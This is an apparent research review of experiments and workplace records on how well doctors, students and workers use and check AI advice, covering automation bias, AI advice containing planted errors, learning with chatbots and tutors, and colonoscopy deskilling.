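Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to send most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI. Hardly anyone would then check the AI's decisions case by case. The result might be different today, because the algorithm dates from 2019 and was given only the X-ray. The radiologists' advantage came from the clinical history, which a current model can also use.

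*Barriers to AI Adoption* cites evidence that hiring managers and judges, like radiologists, make too little use of AI recommendations.

### Doctors and chatbots

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 that made many people doubt the value of a doctor working with a chatbot. Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

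The doctors' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Every surviving transcript from the GPT-4 group includes the doctor consulting it.

The trial did not count how often doctors saw good answers from GPT-4 and rejected them, and some doctors may never have received such answers. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they gave it each whole case with a prompt they had refined beforehand. The doctors wrote their own questions, and more than half of them normally used such tools less than once a month. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, since fatigue does not stop a model from filling in every box of a form. On the final diagnosis alone, the results were too uncertain to show whether GPT-4 had helped.

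Later trials changed how doctors used the model or which doctors took part. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors worked on the same six cases with a version of GPT-4 that had special instructions. The doctors pasted in the whole case, and the model produced its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers, and others gave theirs first.

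A team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan trained doctors to use language models and then ran a trial with GPT-4o. The university says the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led the team. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the results for the 58 doctors who finished.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Together | AI alone |
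|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors, own prompts | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| US doctors, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| US doctors, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

The first row gives medians, and the other rows give means. Doctors deciding with AI kept about 11% of the AI's lead over unaided doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues. With the special version of GPT-4, they kept 83% when the AI answered first and 58% when the doctor did. In Pakistan, they kept about 71%.

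Everett and colleagues credit the gains in their trial to the design of the collaboration, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same as it had a year earlier. That is plausible, but the two trials had different doctors and graders. The trial in Pakistan can't show that training was responsible either, because every doctor in it had received the training. The doctors there also started from a much lower score, so they had more room to improve. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions likewise helped less experienced doctors but not specialists.

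*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial of treatment decisions with 92 US doctors, run from late 2023 to April 2024. Here too, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those with ordinary resources.

A doctor's involvement did not raise the AI's score in any of the four rows. With the special version of GPT-4, the gap between the joint scores and the AI's could be due to chance. In the other rows, the joint scores were clearly lower. Before these trials began, doctors had examined the patients, chosen the tests and written up what seemed important, so the three scores compare doctors and AI only at interpreting a case that someone else has already noticed and described. Goh and colleagues warn that their trial did not test skills such as interviewing patients, and that its results do not justify letting a model diagnose without a doctor's oversight.

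### Chatbots that are wrong on purpose

GPT-4 made too few mistakes on those cases to test whether doctors would catch them, so in the summer of 2025 researchers in Pakistan ran a trial with deliberately added errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six cases and could choose whether to look at GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

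Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those who received advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, they scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors. Under the same assumption, their chance of naming the right diagnosis on those three cases was about 37 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's digest of research for doctors, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

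No group in this trial worked without ChatGPT, so the trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that advice with errors in half the cases is worse than no advice.

Other doctors have resisted bad advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment where an AI gave a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation. Doctors' accuracy held steady, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. Medical students seem to be closer to the laypeople. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 students in which misleading AI explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones did not significantly raise it.

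Together with the aneurysm study, this suggests that knowing a task well protects people from wrong advice about it. The mammography experiment shows that this protection can be weak even after many years of practice, and general training in AI does not replace knowledge of the task.

Doctors may behave differently in a clinic than in a test. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A computer program trained to distinguish the notes of doctors with the chatbot from those of doctors without it did barely better than guessing. The doctors evidently copied little, though the notes would look the same if they were ignoring the chatbot.

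### Consultants beyond the model's limits

Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, summarises a well-known management consulting trial that tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 with 758 participants. On 18 tasks that the researchers thought GPT-4 could do, participants with access to it completed more work, worked faster and produced better answers. On a complex business problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, participants with access to it were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution than those without it.

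The business problem worked much like a planted error, except that GPT-4 made the mistake itself. Unlike the mammography experiment, this one included a group who worked unaided. They did better than the people with GPT-4, which shows that some of those with GPT-4 could have solved the problem themselves.

A current model may easily solve a problem that a 2023 model got wrong, so these results are out of date as a guide to which tasks AI can do. The consultants' difficulty may last longer. The problem looked similar to tasks that GPT-4 did well, so they had no obvious reason to be more careful with it.

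### The pattern across experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Together they tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating content.

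A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging which of the AI's answers to accept. If so, human supervision helps most on tasks where the AI is weak, and as AI improves, there will be more tasks where adding a person lowers the score.

Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments predate today's language models and often used simple classifiers. The results also varied enormously, and nearly 98% of that variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. A person working with AI can also do worse than the AI alone but still much better than the person would alone, as the doctors in Pakistan did.

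Sánchez's October 2026 review finds that AI helps doctors with narrow detection tasks, such as spotting a tumour on an image, but not with open-ended diagnosis. The claim about open-ended diagnosis rests only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, and the later trials in the United States and Pakistan contradict it. The benefits of AI show up in large trials with patients, while the harms show up mostly in small experiments with an unusual number of errors. Researchers usually plan trials to be large enough to detect a benefit but seldom to detect harm, so the lack of strong evidence of harm is only weak evidence of safety.

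### Answering before the AI does

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did no better when they decided before seeing the AI's analysis, which is many people's first idea for preventing over-reliance. They scored 82%, compared with 85% for doctors who saw the analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, and this difference was statistically significant.

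The design may have biased the AI's advice toward the doctors' own answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's independent analysis 48% of the time when the model had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Withholding the doctor's answers until the AI had finished its own analysis would avoid this.

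The trial also did not include planted errors, so it tested whether deciding first raises doctors' scores when the AI is mostly reliable. Doctors who commit to an answer first may still be better at catching a serious AI mistake. Even in this trial, doctors who had answered first made their diagnosis and next steps worse in 12 cases after seeing the AI's analysis, though they improved them in 52.

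### Explanations and warning lights

Another common proposal is to have the AI explain its reasoning, on the theory that a doctor who can follow it will notice errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases. Some radiologists worked alone, while the others received GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

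| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer (last column), which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. GPT-4 was also right on one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. On cases where the AI was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference, although it still showed a benefit in a statistical model that adjusted for correctness. The reasoning may have helped largely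 by making correct advice more convincing.

That would be useful with an AI that is usually right, but it does not make anyone a better supervisor. The ranked list seems to make supervision worse, though each rate comes from only a few wrong answers. It is surprising that doctors followed the first item so readily, since they draw up such lists to keep their minds open.

The newest of these trials tested the effect of stated confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence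 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating for each case was the average of ratings by three language models from different families, so other machines were doing part of the doctor's job of recognising errors. The patient benefits either way, but a hospital could not take the higher scores as proof that its doctors had become better at judging AI. To find out, it would have to measure their scores with the lights off. Everyone who saw the lights also saw the general accuracy figure, so the trial cannot show which of the two helped.

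### When the AI is rarely wrong

The AI systems in all these experiments were often wrong, either because the models were old or because researchers had altered the advice. Newer models have since replaced even ChatGPT-5.1. Someone supervising a much better system has fewer errors to find but may be less able to find them.

Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which a system built from language models correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases. Twenty-one doctors averaged 20%, though they were at a disadvantage because they were generalists and could not search the internet or ask a colleague. Still, a doctor with that score could do little to correct the system. Even if she solved a fifth of the cases it got wrong and never overrode a correct diagnosis, she would raise its accuracy by only three or four percentage points.

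Rare errors also make supervisory competence very slow to measure. If a doctor catches about 30% of an AI's errors, her hospital needs to see how she handles about 80 errors to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points.

| Share of the AI's answers that are wrong | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trials with planted errors in Pakistan | about 160 |
| 10% | about 800 |
| 1% | about 8,000 |

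At 20 cases a day, she would need 400 working days to see 8,000 cases, and the hospital might well have replaced the AI by then. She would face one error a week and miss most of them, often without finding out, so she would have little chance to learn from them.

A hospital could test doctors and give them practice by planting errors in routine work, telling them afterwards which ones they had missed, and correcting the errors before they reached a patient. The results might still overstate how well doctors catch a strong model's own mistakes. People plant errors they know to be wrong, while the model's mistakes are more likely to be on cases where the right answer is hard for anyone to see.

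## Randomised tests of skill after the AI is removed

A person who does well with an AI may do just as well without it, or may have learned nothing from the work. The most direct way to find out is to randomly assign people to work or study with or without AI, then test everyone without it. Most people in these experiments were learning something new, so the tests can detect a failure to acquire skills but not the loss of existing ones. Some AI users did clearly worse on the tests than people who had never had the AI, and others did better.

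### A chatbot and a tutor in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known of these experiments, run in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem resembled one they had just practised, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

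The researchers randomly chose what each class could use during practice. Some classes had only their textbook and notes, some had an open chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT, and the rest had a guided tutor based on the same model. The tutor was instructed to ask for the pupil's own work first and then give hints, but never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

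| Average mark out of 100 | Textbook and notes | Open chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

The open chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same. The 95% confidence interval for the tutor runs from about 9% worse to 7% better, so the tutor probably had little effect on exam marks.

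A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought the chatbot group was stronger than the textbook group, when it was actually weaker. The pupils also misjudged themselves. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought it had helped them do better in the exam.

Copying probably explains most of the harm. When Bastani and colleagues asked the chatbot for the answer, as pupils most often did, it was right only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered practice marks but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, so pupils had apparently not absorbed it. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much, although high-school pupils should be able to catch them. Pupils with the tutor sent more messages and, over the four sessions, increasingly tried the problems themselves.

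The tutor differed from the chatbot both in withholding answers and in having the correct solutions, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils who copied from it would get much better practice marks, but they would have no more reason to learn.

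### Software engineers and a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial with 52 software engineers, run as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, including a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. All could read instructions and search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked.

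Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. It tested whether they could find errors in code, work out what code does, and explain the ideas behind the library. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports average scores of 50% for the engineers who had used AI and 67% for the others. The AI group had finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

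This trial and the Turkish one both have a headline figure of 17%, but the figures measure different things. The pupils' exam marks fell by 17% of the textbook group's average, or about 5 marks out of 100. The engineers' gap was 17 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the other group's score. (The difference Shen and Tamkin calculate, 4.15 points out of 27, is slightly smaller, at 15 percentage points.)

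Anthropic calls the engineers mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The group without AI did better at every level of experience, so prior experience did not make up for skipping the practice.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | Engineers | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
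|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 engineers in the top half of the table averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom half about 69%, close to the score of those who had no AI. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

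The engineers chose how to use AI, so the comparison doesn't show that asking for explanations makes it harmless. Those who asked good questions may have been stronger or more curious to begin with. If they would have scored 80% without AI, AI lowered their scores too. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

Keeping the comparison group from using AI was hard. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. Employers who set take-home tests of unaided skill presumably face the same problem.

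### Skill at finding errors

The engineers who had used AI fell furthest behind on quiz questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but a plausible explanation is that engineers without AI got more practice at working out what had gone wrong. The typical engineer without AI ran into three errors while programming, and the typical AI user ran into one. Many of the errors that AI users avoided, such as calling a function without waiting for it to finish, came from misunderstanding Trio itself.

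Finding errors is also most of what a supervisor of AI does. The invented doctor raised a 90% accurate AI to 91.2% by catching 30% of its errors. If she caught only 20%, and overrode as few correct answers as before, the joint accuracy would be

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.902.

Her contribution would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.2, but the joint result would fall by only one point. A hospital that looked at results alone would probably not notice that she had become almost useless as a check.

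A better AI makes this problem harder to avoid, because code that works the first time gives the user no errors to learn from. But the quiz did not test supervision directly, because a question about finding an error usually reveals that there is one, whereas a supervisor has to suspect it first. An engineer who knows little about Trio can still catch some mistakes by running the program.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to the supervisor's situation by testing people on their own code. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had a coding agent that edited the files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

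Students who used the agent built a more accurate page in less time, but they did much worse on questions about what was in their code and how it worked (*d* above 0.8). Everyone then added features to their own page with only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better at this, but only because they had started with better code. Among students whose first pages were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

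The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew more about web programming built better pages with the chatbot, but with the agent, beginners' pages were as accurate as experts'. The beginners still understood their pages less well than the experts did. A teacher could therefore no longer tell from the pages who could program, as economic models of AI-assisted work predict, but could still find out by asking students about their code.

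### When AI raised unaided scores

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit. In spring 2025 they gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the students could use ChatGPT or other AI tools, and about 70% of those did.

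Students who had been free to use AI scored 63.5% on a test without it straight afterwards, compared with 56.3% for the others. The gain of 0.28 standard deviations puts the average student in the AI group ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Some of the gain may have come from cheating, because more students in the AI group admitted breaking the test rules. Without those students, the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations.

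The students returned a week later for another, unexpected test. No one broke the rules this time, and those who had been allowed AI still scored 3.9 percentage points higher. Their new essays, written without AI, were also rated somewhat better. Neither difference was quite statistically significant.

The two trials may have produced different results because their participants had different instructions and incentives. The engineers were told to finish as fast as possible and earned the same fee whatever they scored. The students' main task was to learn, they could win money for good scores, and most used nearly all of the 35 minutes. Students who were allowed AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most AI users asked it to explain things, and only 9%, or about half a dozen students, used it purely to do the work for them. Those students handed in much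 better essays than the comparison group in the first session, but their advantage was gone a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The well-known cases of harm are therefore not typical, though many of the pooled studies used AI tools designed for teaching. The average may also be too high, because studies with favourable results may be more likely to be published. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a review of AI in mathematics teaching that found signs of this.

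Evidence about professionals is thinner and mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and others in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps senior lawyers could recognise what was good in a draft and learn from it. If so, AI would help least those who most need to learn. But less skilled workers gained in other studies. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adults used AI to answer a work email about a problem, then explained its cause to their boss without AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, those with less education kept some of their gains. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of non-technical consultants whose AI-assisted skill at data science disappeared when they no longer had the AI.

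### Attempting, explaining and revising

These results suggest that people learn from working with AI when they still have to attempt the task, explain it or revise their own work, and when they find out whether they were right. The engineers without AI got this feedback whenever their code failed, while pupils who copied the chatbot's answer had not attempted the task. Customer-support workers kept some of their gains during outages of their AI assistant, which Tsipursky similarly attributes to their having been able to adapt its suggestions and see how customers reacted.

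This is still a hypothesis. Fan points out that researchers have randomised the design of the AI tool, or access to it, but not how much of the thinking people did. That doesn't depend only on the design, because a pupil can use a tutor's hints passively and an engineer can study a complete solution carefully.

The closest tests give people the same AI and steer some of them towards doing more of the work. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, the steered group did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is the comparison of the tutor and the chatbot in Turkey, and another only required pupils to take notes. In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor designed to guide them than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. That result is some evidence against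 the hypothesis, because the students changed how they used the AI but apparently learned no more.

Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathetic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost a standard deviation on most measures. The AI supplied only the feedback, and the participants did everything else. But learners can also get too little guidance. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received specific suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only questions to reflect on. Beginners often did not know what to do with the questions.

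*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils who practised mathematics on a computer. It randomised which pupils had an AI tutor and which had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. After a mistake, pupils with the AI were more likely to get their next attempt right. A week later, the rule alone had not improved test scores. Pupils who had both the rule and the AI did somewhat better on the material they had practised, but the gain was only marginally significant. Requiring more practice may therefore help only if pupils get useful feedback on their mistakes.

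Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026), in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, argue that the decisive step is checking the AI's output. They expect checking to matter most for people with some experience, who can sense that an answer is wrong but cannot yet say why. If they are right, supervising AI would also build the skill needed to supervise it. They present this as a proposition for others to test.

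### Beginners, experts and time

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and tested people immediately, so poor results can reflect discouragement rather than lack of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people. Those who had briefly used AI for mathematics or reading did worse once it was removed and were more likely to give up. Someone who gives up minutes after losing the AI might try harder the next day.

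Delayed tests help rule this out, but they are rare and their results conflict. The Middlebury students were still slightly ahead after a week. Fan cites a study by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that none of the studies it reviews can replace a delayed test of whether people can check an AI's work, the test most directly relevant to supervisory competence.

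The experiments also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, mostly through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more, because users do even less of the work. But an engineer who will always have a reliable agent may never need to know Trio well.

None of these experiments shows whether experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence on that question, a study of colonoscopy specialists described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), comes from clinical records, not a randomised trial. To run such a trial, researchers would have to persuade experienced professionals to be randomly assigned to work with or without AI for months or years. This is becoming harder to arrange, since many programmers in METR's follow-up trial were reluctant to give up AI even for single tasks.

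## Workplace records and surveys where AI is in use

Without long randomised trials, most evidence about experienced professionals comes from the records of clinics, companies and courts. These records can show that performance changed when workplaces adopted AI. To show that AI caused the change, researchers also have to rule out other changes at the same time as the cause.

### Colonoscopy in four Polish clinics

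In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before with the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

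| | Before AI arrived | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) from 28.4%, a relative fall of about 21%. At their old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145.

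Most of the missed growths were probably less dangerous ones. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and the share of patients found to have cancer went from 0.8% to 1.2%. Advanced adenomas and cancer are both rare, though, so a change in either could easily have gone undetected.

### Patients, workload and the choice of cases

The clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors did not choose which patients it was used for. If they had used it for some kinds of patient and not others, the two groups without AI would not have been comparable.

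Patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period were slightly younger (a median age of 59, down from 62), which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45%, up from 38%), which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period, almost the same as without the adjustment. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could have missed a change in the mix of patients.

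Such a change is plausible, because Poland suspended its national bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics gave the freed places to people on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the results. The doctors may have been hurrying, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. It is also unclear whether they were busier overall, since the extra patients partly replaced people who would have come for screening. Sánchez adds that the season may have mattered, as the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter.

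One clinic accounts for much of the fall. Its rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, while the combined rate of the other three dropped from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the largest falls may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the best clinic fell furthest, but it is a weaker explanation for why rates fell at all four.

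The most puzzling result is the Polish doctors' detection rate with the AI on, which was 25.3%. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the doctors had become worse only at working without AI, their rate with it should have been at least as high as the earlier 28.4%, although after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the doctors were looking less carefully even with the AI on.

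Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect from the same figures that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI, because doctors in those trials may also have become worse at colonoscopies without it.

### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because the doctors kept practising without AI. They performed 648 colonoscopies that way in the later period, only 18% fewer than in the earlier one. They are unlikely to have lost in three months an ability that they had built up over decades and were still using on nearly half their patients.

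A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. A missed adenoma is as bad for the patient either way, but the distinction matters to the clinic because a reminder might restore its doctors' attention, whereas a lost ability would take retraining.

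In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. They advise measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with the AI off.

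In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori called the study "hypothesis-generating" and said better trials must determine whether the effect is real.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is gone

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

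| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Given the statistical uncertainty, it could have fallen lastingly by up to about 5 points, slightly less than the fall in Poland. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Afterwards their rate stayed somewhat higher than at the start, but this difference disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the colonoscopies. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

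Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. Temporary harm would fit a lapse in attention better than a lost skill. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing small polyps. Since the AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, they may never have relied on it.

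The Norwegian trial has its own weakness, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came on average nearly a year and a half after the first, so they should have improved with practice. A loss of skill from using AI could have cancelled out some of that improvement without anyone noticing.

Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and others, which found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its result "a reassuring signal".

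*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether doctors who learn with AI from the start acquire the skill at all. It reports that Polish trainees taught with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those taught without it. The study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

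### Customer support during outages

Records from customer support suggest that people can also learn from AI at work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions for a business software company. An AI system based on GPT-3, an early language model, read each chat and suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. The company gave workers the system at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting.

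Workers with the AI resolved 15% more problems per hour. The increase was 36% for the least skilled fifth. The most skilled fifth showed no significant increase, and the share of problems they resolved fell slightly.

Those figures measure performance with AI assistance, so they do not show whether anyone had learned anything. To check for learning, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at AI outages lasting from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing it. The share of chats without AI suggestions, normally 30% to 40%, rose to almost 100% that morning.

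An outage like this is a natural test of how workers perform without AI. They did not choose when it happened, so they could not prepare for it or put off difficult customers until the AI was back. A worker who chooses to go without AI may do so only for easy chats. Some outages also affected only people who had logged in after the crash or whose computers used a particular server, which was unrelated to their skill.

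Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not know which chats had ended with a solution, so they measured how long each chat took. Compared with before the AI was introduced, chats were 10% to 15% shorter when it was working and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Outages are unlikely to have made workers faster, so the larger drop during them mostly reflects how rough the estimates are. Outages were rare, and customers may have had different problems during them.

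The change over time is better evidence of learning. Workers who lost the AI after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. The improvement appeared only among workers who followed the AI's suggestions closely in their first month. Following the suggestions may have helped them learn, but these workers chose to follow them and may simply have been keener to learn.

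Workers therefore seem to have kept some of their speed, but the study cannot show how much of the 15% gain in solved problems they kept. A short chat may also mean the customer gave up.

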